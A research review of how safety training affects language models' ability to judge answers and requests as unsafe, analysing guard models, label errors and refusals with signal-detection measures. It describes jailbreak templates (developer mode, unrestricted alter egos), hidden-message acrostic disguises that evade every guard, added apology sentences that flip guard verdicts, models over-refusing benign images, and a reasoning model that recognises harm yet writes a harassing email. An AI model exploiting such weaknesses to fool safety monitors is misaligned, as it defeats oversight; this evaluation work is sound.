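Safety training could shift a model's criterion for judging answers unsafe, because it rewards refusals and a model that refuses more may also condemn more answers. The closest evidence concerns instructions rather than training. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and counted how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests. Of the variation that other factors did not explain, the kind of prompt explained 28.6 percent for criterion (how readily a model refuses) but only 8.0 percent for sensitivity (how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones). All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse without reliably improving their sensitivity.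 However, the study measured refusals of requests, not judgements of answers, and its three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Training can also affect sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, but it corrected the poor answers of several models when they judged whether negated statements were true. Neither task involves safety, but the results show that a before-and-after study needs to measure both quantities.

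Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts was written by AI. An ideal judge adds the change in prior log-odds to its own evidence, so its log-odds that a text is AI-written should rise by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, when the stated share goes from 50 to 80 percent. Models before post-training shifted their log-odds by less than the ideal amount, and most post-trained models shifted theirs by more. A verification prompt that hints at how common unsafe answers are could therefore affect a model differently before and after post-training.

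The formula for $d'$ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If their widths differ, changing the criterion alone can change the calculated $d'$. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a corrected measure for unequal widths and notes that AUROC needs no assumption about the curves. When only one recall and one false positive rate are available, $d'$ is still a useful check on F1, but small differences in $d'$ mean little.

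### Errors in the labels

Part of any score reflects the labeller, usually a guard model or a strong language model. Since Llama-Guard matched human labels 88.2 percent of the time in Jiang and colleagues' tests, a verifier that agreed with the people every time would have scored only 88.2 percent against it. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the verifier's own, a verifier with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

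$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e = e+(1-2e)\,a$$

With $e=0.118$, a real improvement of ten points appears as 7.6 points. The distortion is worse if the verifier's errors are related to the labeller's, because the verifier is then marked correct when it repeats the labeller's mistakes.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, measured how much guards differ. They wrote 538 risky Chinese requests based on an internal safety policy, then disguised them in 21 ways to produce 8,877 more. Four large models answered every request, producing 37,660 request-answer pairs. Three strong language models labelled each pair safe, unsafe or disputed, and a fourth reviewed their disagreements. Three human experts then checked samples blind, from 20 percent of unanimous cases to 80 percent of three-way splits, and their labels overrode the models'.

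The table shows how seven guards did on the answers to disguised requests. About 20 percent of these answers were unsafe. The last two columns give $d'$ and $c$, calculated from the published rates.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.39 |
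| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 0.53 | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 0.53 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.35 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 0.34 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 0.21 | −0.66 | −0.16 |

WildGuard's F1 is 0.34, barely above the 0.33 it would get at this base rate by labelling every answer unsafe. Its sensitivity is close to that of Llama Guard 4, whose F1 is 15 points higher, but its criterion for calling an answer unsafe is much stricter. It has the best precision of the seven models. Changing how disputed verdicts are treated shifts Qwen3Guard's criterion a lot but hardly changes its sensitivity.

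PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones. On three role-play templates, which give the model an unrestricted alter ego, claim that a developer mode is active, or cast the model as a norm-breaking confidant, it flagged between 98.66 and 99.95 percent of the safe answers. It labelled almost every answer there "unsafe", presumably in reaction to the request, since most of the answers were safe. Judged by recall alone, it would look excellent on these templates.

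All seven guards shared other blind spots. Two of the disguises hid a message in the first characters of successive lines or other units of text. These had the highest rates of unsafe answers, averaging 91 and 70 percent, but no guard caught more than 26.4 percent of the unsafe answers to the first or 13.8 percent of those to the second. A test that took its labels from one of these guards would record most of those answers as safe and would mark down a verifier that spotted the hidden message.

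A judge can score low against someone else's labels because it follows a different rule, which explains some of the disagreement. In one example, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers, and the model translates it faithfully. Yang and colleagues' policy counts the translation as unsafe because it repeats the message without correcting it. MD-Judge also classified it as unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard did not. YuFeng-XGuard would be right under a policy that permits faithful translation.

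Surface wording is another source of error, and it matters particularly here because safety training changes how answers are worded. Feng and colleagues added refusal sentences to harmful answers, and also tested control sentences, such as one about the capital of France, to check whether extra text alone would mislead guards. When the sentences were placed at the start of the answer, at least one of three refusals reversed WildGuard's verdict on 37.7 percent of 282 harmful answers, compared with 0.7 percent for the controls. Without added sentences, WildGuard caught only 67.4 percent of these answers, so the refusals overturned more than half of its correct verdicts.

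More complete refusals reversed more verdicts. The words "I cannot" alone reversed 4.6 percent of verdicts, a full sentence of refusal reversed 21.4 percent, and the same sentence with an apology reversed 37.7 percent. Feng and colleagues then suppressed a small set of internal components in seven of the guards, which cut the average reversal rate by about four fifths, to 3.4 percent, and left ordinary detection largely intact. The shortcut is therefore partly separable from the rest of what a guard has learned, but guards in general use do not have these components suppressed.

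General-purpose language models have a similar weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 of them as safety judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other areas. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology. The two were otherwise identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 percent for the apologetic copy, and GPT-4o had one of 83 percent. Command R had a net preference of 49 percent for the answer without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

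In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had judges compare answers from two different models, with the apology added to one model's answers. That model's win rate moved by at most 15 percentage points. More generally, judges that agreed more with human annotators were not reliably more resistant to such cues. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing the safer of two answers is a different task from labelling a single answer.

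Using several judges helps only where their errors differ. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that four models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than chance on average. One of them, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 across the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, so a better threshold would not have made it reliable. On responses that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17 percent, and for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

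These results probably understate how well judges perform in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removes the plain refusals that nearly any judge labels correctly and keeps the cases that mislead automatic judges.

Fine-tuning can also produce text that guard models were never trained on. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a model trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer safety prompts with single letters. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A study that collects new answers after training could therefore mistake broken output for harmful output. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed set of answers.

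Verdicts vary even when nothing relevant changes. *Jagged Judges* tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by repeating the same prompt, adding a random string to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments. The models changed between 2 and 9 percent of their verdicts on average. Judges were likely to be uncertain about the test items, so the rate may be lower on a typical test set. Even so, a change of two or three points after training, measured in a single run, could be noise.

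### Verdicts that never arrive

Some outputs contain no verdict, because the model refuses to discuss the material or ignores the required format. Every way of scoring these outputs depends on an assumption. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, an 8-billion-parameter model gave neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of 1,200 replies. When these replies were counted as wrong, its accuracy was 84.8 percent, lower than that of a model half its size. When they were left out, its accuracy was 93.7 percent.

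Refusals are a bigger problem than formatting errors, because a model is most likely to refuse the material being tested. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked GPT-4o mini to classify 497 internet memes as hateful or not. The model refused in 144 cases and gave ten replies that could not be parsed. They coded each refusal as "hateful", assuming that the safety filters react to hateful content.

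The paper describes its performance figures as covering only the 343 memes that received a real verdict. But the confusion matrix also includes refusals, because its 113 true positives, 104 false positives, 12 false negatives and 258 true negatives add up to 487. Only 73 of the 217 "hateful" predictions in the matrix were real verdicts, and the other 144 were refusals counted as "hateful".

The resulting F1 is 0.66. To see how much the coding matters, suppose that 75 of the 144 refused memes were hateful, which is the same proportion as among all 217 "hateful" predictions. (The published counts allow any number from 40 to 113.) The score then depends on the rule:

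| Treatment of the 144 refusals | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "hateful" | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Left out | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Counted as "not hateful" | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The first rule counts refusals as judgements that the model may never have made. GPT-4o mini also refused to process a popular meme image of Leonardo DiCaprio and a photograph of a Pride parade, even without any text, and those refusals are hard to interpret as considered judgements that the images were hateful. The third rule treats a refusal as approval, which is no more plausible. Leaving refusals out changes the base rate and removes items that are unlikely to be a random sample.

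Excluding the answers that a model declines to judge is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons. If safety training makes a model decline to discuss the most harmful answers, the trained version is tested on a different set of answers from the original. Comparing the two versions only on answers that both judged makes the test the same, but it does not measure how well the trained version can judge the answers it declined to discuss.

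Researchers who can see the model's word scores can also force a choice. Villuri and colleagues restricted their 8-billion-parameter model to the words "yes" and "no", and its accuracy rose to 94.3 percent. This method recovers a preference even from a model that would have written something else, but they did not test whether it works as well on a model trained to refuse. With ordinary text output, researchers need to report the share of missing verdicts alongside the score. Yang and colleagues include it in their proposed minimum report for a safety judge, along with recall, precision, the false positive rate and the rule for disputed verdicts. In their own test, the guards with missing verdicts lost few cases. The worst, NeMo Guard, gave 625 unusable outputs out of 35,508.

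## Judging responses before and after safety training

In a 2026 ICML paper, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether safety training makes models better at judging answers. They trained three models to give safer answers and measured how well each one judged a fixed set of answers before and after training. The models' own answers became much safer, but their judgements did not reliably improve.

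### The experiment

The three reasoning models have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which DeepSeek made by training smaller existing models on text from DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they reason well but have had little safety training.

Each model first answered jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. Zhang and colleagues removed the reasoning and had a guard model label each final answer safe or unsafe. They then had every version of the answering model judge the same requests and answers against a safety specification, and scored the verdicts by F1.

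The supervised training made four passes through STAR-1 and its 915 harmless requests. The reinforcement learning used GRPO on about 3,900 harmful and harmless requests, plus 3,000 mathematics problems to preserve general reasoning.

The first set of labels came from Llama-Guard-3-8B. Against these labels, the 8B model's F1 fell at each stage of training, and the 7B model's stayed close to the score for random guessing. For a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, label responses using the specification from the verification prompt. The table lists those F1 scores below the attack success rates (ASR) on WildJailbreak, which still rely on Llama-Guard.

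| | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, original model | 56.0% | 48.4% | 44.4% |
| ASR, after STAR-1 | 30.0% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| ASR, after GRPO | 12.4% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| F1, random guessing | 62.4 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| F1, original model | 48.4 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| F1, after STAR-1 | 32.2 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| F1, after GRPO | 54.7 | 64.7 | 73.4 |

STAR-1 cut the ASR by 26 to 30 percentage points and lowered F1 in all three models, by 12 to 17 points. GRPO cut the ASR further. Compared with the original models, it raised F1 by 6.3 points in the 7B model and 2.3 points in the 14B model, and lowered it by 6.9 points in the 8B model.

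It is unclear how much of the GRPO result reflects reinforcement learning alone, because Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO both on the original models and on models already trained on STAR-1, and they do not specify which of these the F1 scores describe. The ASR row is for GRPO on the original models. If the F1 scores are too, reinforcement learning had little effect on verification. If they describe GRPO after STAR-1, it raised F1 by 22.5, 5.4 and 19.5 points from the supervised stage, reversing some or all of the drop from supervised training.

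### What random guessing means

The F1 scores are hard to interpret without the base rate, which Zhang and colleagues do not report for the Claude labels. The base rate can be estimated from the random-guessing scores, but they do not define random guessing. It could mean flipping a coin for each answer, or saying "unsafe" as often as unsafe answers occur. The estimates below are calculated from the published F1 scores and do not appear in the paper.

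If a fraction $p$ of responses are unsafe, labelling them by coin flip gives an F1 score of $F = p/(p+0.5)$, so $p = 0.5F/(1-F)$. Guessing "unsafe" with probability $p$ instead gives an F1 score of $p$, so the random score equals the base rate.

| | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, if random means a coin flip | 83% | 88% | 76% |
| F1 for always saying "unsafe" | 91 | 94 | 87 |
| Unsafe answers, if random means guessing at the base rate | 62% | 64% | 60% |
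| F1 for always saying "unsafe" | 77 | 78 | 75 |

Another result in the same paper favours the coin-flip reading. GPT-4o counted only 14.8, 20.8 and 30.4 percent of the original 7B, 8B and 14B models' responses to jailbreaks as safe, which leaves 85, 79 and 70 percent unsafe, closer to the coin-flip estimates. Llama-Guard's attack success rates of 56, 48 and 44 percent are closer to the other estimates, but Claude models may be stricter labellers than Llama-Guard. Mou and colleagues used older versions of both to label the same answers from six chat models, and Claude 3 counted 15 to 27 percentage points more of them as unsafe. Adding a gap of that size to Llama-Guard's rates here would put the base rates roughly between the two sets of estimates. The coin-flip reading therefore seems more likely, but the evidence does not settle the matter.

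Under both readings, all nine F1 scores for the original and safety-trained models are lower than the score for labelling every answer unsafe. If the baseline is a coin flip, so are the scores of even two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues trained directly on verification, which ranged from 85.9 to 89.3 across the three. At these base rates, labelling every answer unsafe is an unfair standard for any judge that tries to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

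The comparison with random guessing is misleading in the opposite direction. A coin flip marks half of all answers as unsafe, and a judge that flags fewer can score lower even if every answer it flags is unsafe. For example, a judge that caught 32 percent of unsafe answers and never flagged a safe one would have an F1 of 0.48, the same as the original 7B model and well below the random score of 0.62. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat scores below the random baseline as a sign that a model lacks an understanding of safety.

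### How many unsafe answers the models missed

The F1 scores put limits on recall, the share of unsafe answers that a model catches, though they do not measure how well the models tell safe answers from unsafe ones. For a given F1, recall is lowest when the model never flags a safe answer. Recall is then $F/(2-F)$, which for the 7B model after STAR-1 is $0.322/1.678$, or 19 percent. If the model flags some safe answers too, its recall must be higher to give the same F1. A judge with no ability flags safe and unsafe answers equally often, and its recall is $pF/(2p-F)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are unsafe.

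Assuming that every version judges at least as well as chance, the ranges below cover both estimates of the base rate.

| Implied recall | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32–40% | 56–82% | 55–86% |
| After STAR-1 | 19–22% | 42–55% | 37–49% |
| After GRPO | 38–49% | 48–66% | 58–94% |

After STAR-1, the 7B model called about four in five unsafe answers safe, and the 14B model missed at least half of them. For all three models, the range after STAR-1 lies entirely below the range for the original, though only just for the 8B model. After STAR-1, the models were therefore less likely to flag an unsafe answer, even though they were also less likely to write one. The ranges for GRPO overlap with those for the original models, so they don't support the same conclusion.

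### Lost sensitivity or a changed threshold

The fall in recall after STAR-1 could reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion, and the F1 score is not enough to tell which. The next table takes the 7B model as an example, with a base rate of 83 percent and an assumed sensitivity of $d'=1$ before training. The F1 scores match the published ones, but the other values are illustrative.

| | Recall | False positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ | F1 |
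|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 7% | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| After training, only the criterion changes | 19% | 3% | 1.0 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| After training, only sensitivity changes | 20% | 14% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

A shift in the model's criterion or a loss of sensitivity could each account for the whole fall in F1. If only the criterion shifted, the model can still recognise unsafe answers, and a different prompt or threshold might restore its F1. If only sensitivity fell, the model has lost most of that ability. The false positive rate would distinguish the two cases, since it falls to 3 percent in the first and rises to 14 percent in the second, but Zhang and colleagues report only F1.

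Recall could also have fallen because STAR-1 made the models refuse to judge harmful material, leaving some replies without a verdict. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they scored such replies. If they counted these as "safe" and the models were otherwise unchanged, refusals in about 40 percent of cases for the 7B model, 24 percent for the 8B model and 33 percent for the 14B model would be enough to produce the observed drops.

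The over-refusal results give some reason to doubt this explanation. After training on STAR-1, the 14B model still answered 94.0 percent of harmless XSTest requests, down from 95.6 percent, yet it had the largest fall in F1. But XSTest is only a rough guide, because a model that answers harmless questions may still refuse to review a harmful answer.

General damage from fine-tuning is a less likely cause, because the 14B model became slightly better at mathematics while its F1 for verification fell by 17 points. Its score on the MATH test rose from 88.2 to 89.6 percent after fine-tuning on STAR-1. The 7B model's score fell from 89.2 to 88.8 percent, and the 8B model's from 85.2 to 81.8 percent.

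The training data suggest a more specific cause, which nobody seems to have tested. A model trained on STAR-1 might learn to assume that any response to a harmful request is safe, or might, like some guard models, treat cautious wording as proof of safety. Testing the trained models on harmful answers with and without ethical reminders would show whether they relied on such wording.

### How far the result can be trusted

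Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of answers in the verification test, but their other tests use 250 WildJailbreak prompts. With 250 answers, sampling error alone would give each F1 score a standard error of roughly three to four points. The drops after STAR-1 would then be about 2.5 to 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, even if the two versions of each model had judged separate samples. They judged the same answers, which probably makes the comparison more precise. The changes after GRPO are smaller, and the 14B model's rise of 2.3 points could easily be chance.

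That calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report one score per model and method, with no repeats from different random seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. They measured the safety of answers, but verification scores may be just as unstable. Chance is a less likely explanation for the STAR-1 result than for the GRPO result, because only with STAR-1 did scores move in the same direction in all three models.

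The scores also seem to depend on the labeller. The 8B model scored lower after reinforcement learning than after supervised training when judged against Llama-Guard's labels, but 5.4 points higher against Claude's. If both comparisons used the same starting point for GRPO, which they may not have, changing the labeller reversed the order. A strict labeller also lowers the recall of a model that applies a looser standard. Some of these models' apparent failure to recognise harm could therefore be disagreement about borderline answers, but measuring how much would require human labels.

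The verification test covered only one supervised recipe, STAR-1, which has a small training set. SafeChain, whose data do not cite a specification, might have had a different effect, and so might training that teaches a model to give partial help instead of refusing.

The test answers all came from the original models, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a trained model judges the unsafe answers it still gives. Those answers matter most if the model is to check its own work, and they may be harder to judge because they come from jailbreaks that succeeded despite the training. In *SalamahBench*, a test of Arabic models, the accuracy of models used as safety judges varied substantially depending on which model had written the answers.

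Using the original models' answers could also have favoured the trained versions, because they would no longer give many of those answers. If models accept their own unsafe answers too readily, as they did their own errors in the medical study, F1 should have risen slightly after training even if the models had become no better at recognising unsafe answers. This makes the drop after STAR-1 more notable.

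### Comparisons with base models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports the measures missing from the DeepSeek experiment. The IBM researchers compared three base models, which had only been pretrained, with their post-trained "instruct" versions. They gave each model a request and an answer and asked whether the answer was harmful. Two of the test sets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, use human labels. The table shows each score before and after post-training.

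| Model | BeaverTails, F1 | BeaverTails, AUROC | SafeRLHF, F1 | SafeRLHF, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.734 → 0.725 | 0.520 → 0.811 | 0.726 → 0.719 | 0.657 → 0.794 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.637 → 0.799 | 0.778 → 0.875 | 0.615 → 0.795 | 0.677 → 0.861 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.725 → 0.371 | 0.555 → 0.809 | 0.704 → 0.383 | 0.657 → 0.702 |

AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose in all six comparisons, but F1 fell in four of them. On a third set, responses to XSTest requests, both measures rose for all three models.

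Mistral on BeaverTails is the extreme case. After post-training, its F1 halved and its recall fell from 93.8 to 23.1 percent, even though it had become better at distinguishing harmful answers from safe ones. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 57 percent of the answers were harmful and that the base model also flagged about 86 percent of the safe ones. Its F1 of 0.725 is almost exactly what a program would get by labelling every answer harmful. After post-training, the false positive rate was about 2 percent. In terms of signal detection, $d'$ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3, while the criterion $c$ moved from about −1.3 to 1.4, a far stricter threshold for labelling an answer harmful.

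The same could be true of the models trained on STAR-1, whose recall also fell, though the IBM results do not show that it is. They do show that a lower F1 is not enough to conclude that a model has lost ability.

These results are weaker evidence that safety training itself improves verification. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and a better grasp of the instruction could account for much of the gain. Whatever improved Mistral's judging did not make its answers robustly safe. Mou and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 47 percent of jailbreaks, the highest rate among 13 chat models.

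The base models also received a single sentence of instruction, whereas the instruct models received a longer prompt that gave them the role of a safety agent. Azmat and colleagues chose each prompt to get the best performance from that type of model. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it means that the prompt changes along with the training. Even with four worked examples, the base models had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.72 on BeaverTails, while the instruct models scored between 0.81 and 0.88.

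### Learning the safe answer without choosing it

An older experiment changed only the answers that models were trained to give, as STAR-1 does, and tested whether they could then pick out a safe answer. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 75 safety questions, each written in an open form, which the model had to answer itself, and a multiple-choice form, in which it had to select the better of the supplied answers, including a safe one and a harmful one. The researchers swapped the order of the options and counted a question as passed only if the model chose correctly each time.

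They then fine-tuned two chat models, the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 and the 16-billion-parameter MOSS-SFT, to answer the open questions with the text of the safe options. The share of safe answers to the 75 open questions rose from 85.3 to 100 percent for ChatGLM2 and from 94.7 to 100 percent for MOSS-SFT. On the multiple-choice form, ChatGLM2 improved from 13 correct answers (17.3 percent) to 22 (29.3 percent), while MOSS-SFT fell from 8 (10.7 percent) to 5 (6.7 percent).

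The models had been trained to produce the text of the right option, but this hardly helped them select it, and they still usually failed to do so. Learning to generate safe answers therefore need not carry over to judging them. Wang, Teng and colleagues conclude that such models have learned a style of answering without understanding what makes an answer safe.

The scores may exaggerate the models' lack of understanding, though. Each question presented its two options in both orders, so random choices would pass a quarter of the questions, and three of the four scores are lower than that. A model that always picked the first option would pass none, however well it could recognise harm. Both models did much better on multiple-choice science questions, where ChatGLM2 scored 71 percent and MOSS-SFT 52 percent, so they could handle the format to some extent. But a preference for one position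 may have a stronger effect when a model is less sure which option the instruction calls for. Choosing between two answers also differs from judging one, and both models are far behind current ones.

In both *Fake Alignment* and the DeepSeek experiment, supervised training on safe answers made the models' own answers safer but did not reliably improve how well they judged answers. The two studies were three years apart and used different models, data and tests.

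*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about other training methods. It put models through five rounds of preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and compared the models' own safety judgements with GPT-4o-mini's. Mistral consistently rated its answers as safer than GPT-4o-mini did. Meditron-8B, a medical model, moved from permissive answers to strict refusals, but its own evaluations understated the change. Training on safer answers evidently did not align the models' judgements with GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-4o-mini's judgements can also be wrong, and if each round used new answers, the differences could not be attributed to a change in judging alone.

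### Larger models

The experiments above used models with at most 16 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect larger ones to behave differently. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters pick the more helpful, honest and harmless response in each of 438 pairs. Of these pairs, 221 were older comparisons and 217 were harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. The best models were right on well over 90 percent of the older comparisons. Accuracy rose with model size, and writing out reasoning first helped the larger models significantly, whereas it did not help most of the chat models tested by Mou and colleagues.

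The models that judged these pairs had been either pretrained only or trained to be helpful, with no training in harmlessness. Large models could therefore recognise many harmful responses without having been trained to avoid writing them. Bai and colleagues relied on this ability when they had a model choose the less harmful of two answers according to a written principle, and used its choices to train another model to be harmless.

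This leaves safety training less room to improve verification in a large model, but it does not show whether the training preserves that ability. Testing this would require giving the models the same comparisons again after harmlessness training. There seems to be no published before-and-after test of response judging in a model larger than MOSS-SFT, although laboratories' system cards for new models may contain one.

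## Judging requests before and after safety training

Some experiments find that models judge the safety of requests better after safety training, but these experiments did not test judgements of answers. *AfriGuard*, the study of safety in African languages, reports one of the largest gains. It fine-tuned small chat models on helpful answers and refusals, without any safety labels, and the models then labelled requests as safe or unsafe more accurately than before.

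### Training on answers in African languages

The AfriGuard researchers had xAI's model Grok 3 write scenarios set in particular African countries. For each scenario, it wrote two safe and two unsafe requests, with an answer to each. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as refugee aid organisations in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A safe request asks how to register a charity there, and the answer lists the legal steps. An unsafe request asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency, and the answer is a refusal with reasons. Google Translate translated the texts into ten African languages. Native speakers corrected the translations and labelled each request as safe or unsafe.

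The researchers trained models on these data in two ways. In the plain version, a model learned to produce the answer to each request. In the structured version, it learned to write a safety label and a category of harm before the answer. Each run made a single pass through 46,306 examples. For the test, the models labelled about 1,000 requests per language, both in the African language and in English translation. These requests came from scenarios that were not in the training data.

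Plain training raised the weighted F1 of Tiny Aya Earth, a multilingual model from Cohere, from 75.5 to 86.8 percent on requests in African languages. Structured training, which adds explicit labels, brought no further gain, with a score of 86.4 percent. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, improved mainly on the English translations, where plain training raised its score from 41.8 to 82.0 percent. Structured training helped it less, but the test may have been unfair to that version because it compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the start of the reply, while the model still favoured starting with the tag it had learned.

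Both models' own answers also improved with plain training. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well the answers handled safety risks, on a scale from 0 to 100. In African languages, the average score rose from 50.3 to 68.7 for Tiny Aya Earth and from 50.5 to 73.9 for AfriqueQwen. Structured training raised Tiny Aya Earth's average to 66.4 but lowered AfriqueQwen's to 38.5.

### How much of the gain is a change in bias

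AfriqueQwen's original score of 41.8 is below the 50 expected from a coin flip on a balanced test like this one, and not far above the 33 for giving every request the same verdict. A model that could not recognise harm would score 41.8 if it gave one verdict 87.5 percent of the time, but so would a model that flagged every unsafe request and 92 percent of the safe ones. The published score is an average over ten sets of requests and five wordings of the instruction, so it may also combine cases where the model always gave one verdict with cases where it did better.

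A change in response bias alone could therefore account for the whole gain. Under the signal detection model, a judge with a sensitivity of about 1.8 scores 82 if it is neutral, but about 42 if it is biased enough towards "unsafe" to flag 92 percent of safe requests. *AfriGuard* does not report which verdict AfriqueQwen favoured, but the weaker open models it tested tended to flag too many safe requests.

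Other results also suggest that much of AfriqueQwen's gain came from correcting a bias. Before training, it classified requests slightly better in African languages than in English, yet its answers handled risk better in English, with an average grade of 70.5 compared with 50.5 in African languages. A poor grasp of harm in English would not explain both results. Plain training also made the model worse at sorting requests into ten categories of harm, which is hard to reconcile with a better understanding of them.

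Tiny Aya Earth provides better evidence of real improvement. A weighted F1 of 75.5 on a balanced test requires an accuracy of at least 75.5 percent, so the model was not giving the same verdict on every request. A change in bias could still explain the rise. A judge that caught 55 percent of unsafe requests and flagged 2 percent of safe ones would score about 75, and the same judge would score about 87 if it had no bias towards either verdict. But plain training also made this model better at classifying harm into categories, which a change in its readiness to say "unsafe" would not do.

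The improvement may not carry over to requests from real users. Grok 3 wrote the training and test requests from the same instructions, which asked for both benign requests and highly dangerous or illegal ones. In the Goma example, the safe request is a short question and the unsafe one is a detailed order. A model could score well on new scenarios from the same source by learning differences of this kind. The researchers also left variation between training runs to future work.

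### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

Other studies suggest that models often recognise harmful requests long before they learn to refuse them. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 jailbreaks made with ReNeLLM, a program that rewrites harmful requests and embeds them in ordinary-looking tasks. Each model responded to the requests and, in a separate step, labelled them harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5-72B labelled all of them harmful but gave safe answers to only 21 percent.

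*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a similar gap in smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84 percent of a set of ReNeLLM jailbreaks but resisted only 8 percent. With another attack, Llama 3.1 8B recognised every request but resisted only 34 percent.

Every request in these tests was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored perfectly. Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* by using AUROC, which also depends on how a model scores harmless requests. Seven reasoning models and six ordinary chat models all detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models gave highly harmful answers. One reasoning model, asked for a sexist email about a colleague, wrote in its chain of thought that such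 a message could be harassment, then produced the email because the user had requested it.

How often models identify a harm but still give guidance that would help cause it depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) graded open-weight models on both behaviours and found them together in 4 percent of cases about trafficking and 79 percent of cases about surveillance. A model might explain why a surveillance system would violate civil liberties and then design one when the request presented it as an operational task.

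If a model already separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, safety training can hardly improve its sensitivity. Training has more room to help where the model recognises harmful requests less reliably, as with some disguised requests and with languages that are scarce in the training data.

A prompt can make models use much of their ability to recognise harmful requests, with no extra training. SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), a prompt by Ding, Kuang and colleagues, instructs the model to check both the meaning of a request and the structure of the task, then refuse if either is harmful and help otherwise. With SAGE, the attack success rate averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 57 to 1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 67 to 1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74 to 5 percent for Gemma 2 9B. This rate is the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase, so harmless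 answers can count as successful attacks.

Checking the request was not always enough. On two strong attacks, a prompt that combined the checks with a rule for acting on their result cut the attack success rate on Gemma from 98 percent to zero. With only the checks, the rate was still 87 percent, and with only the rule, it was 84 percent. The checks alone seem to have helped more than the 87 percent figure implies, since they lowered GPT-4o's average harmfulness rating from 4.45 to 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

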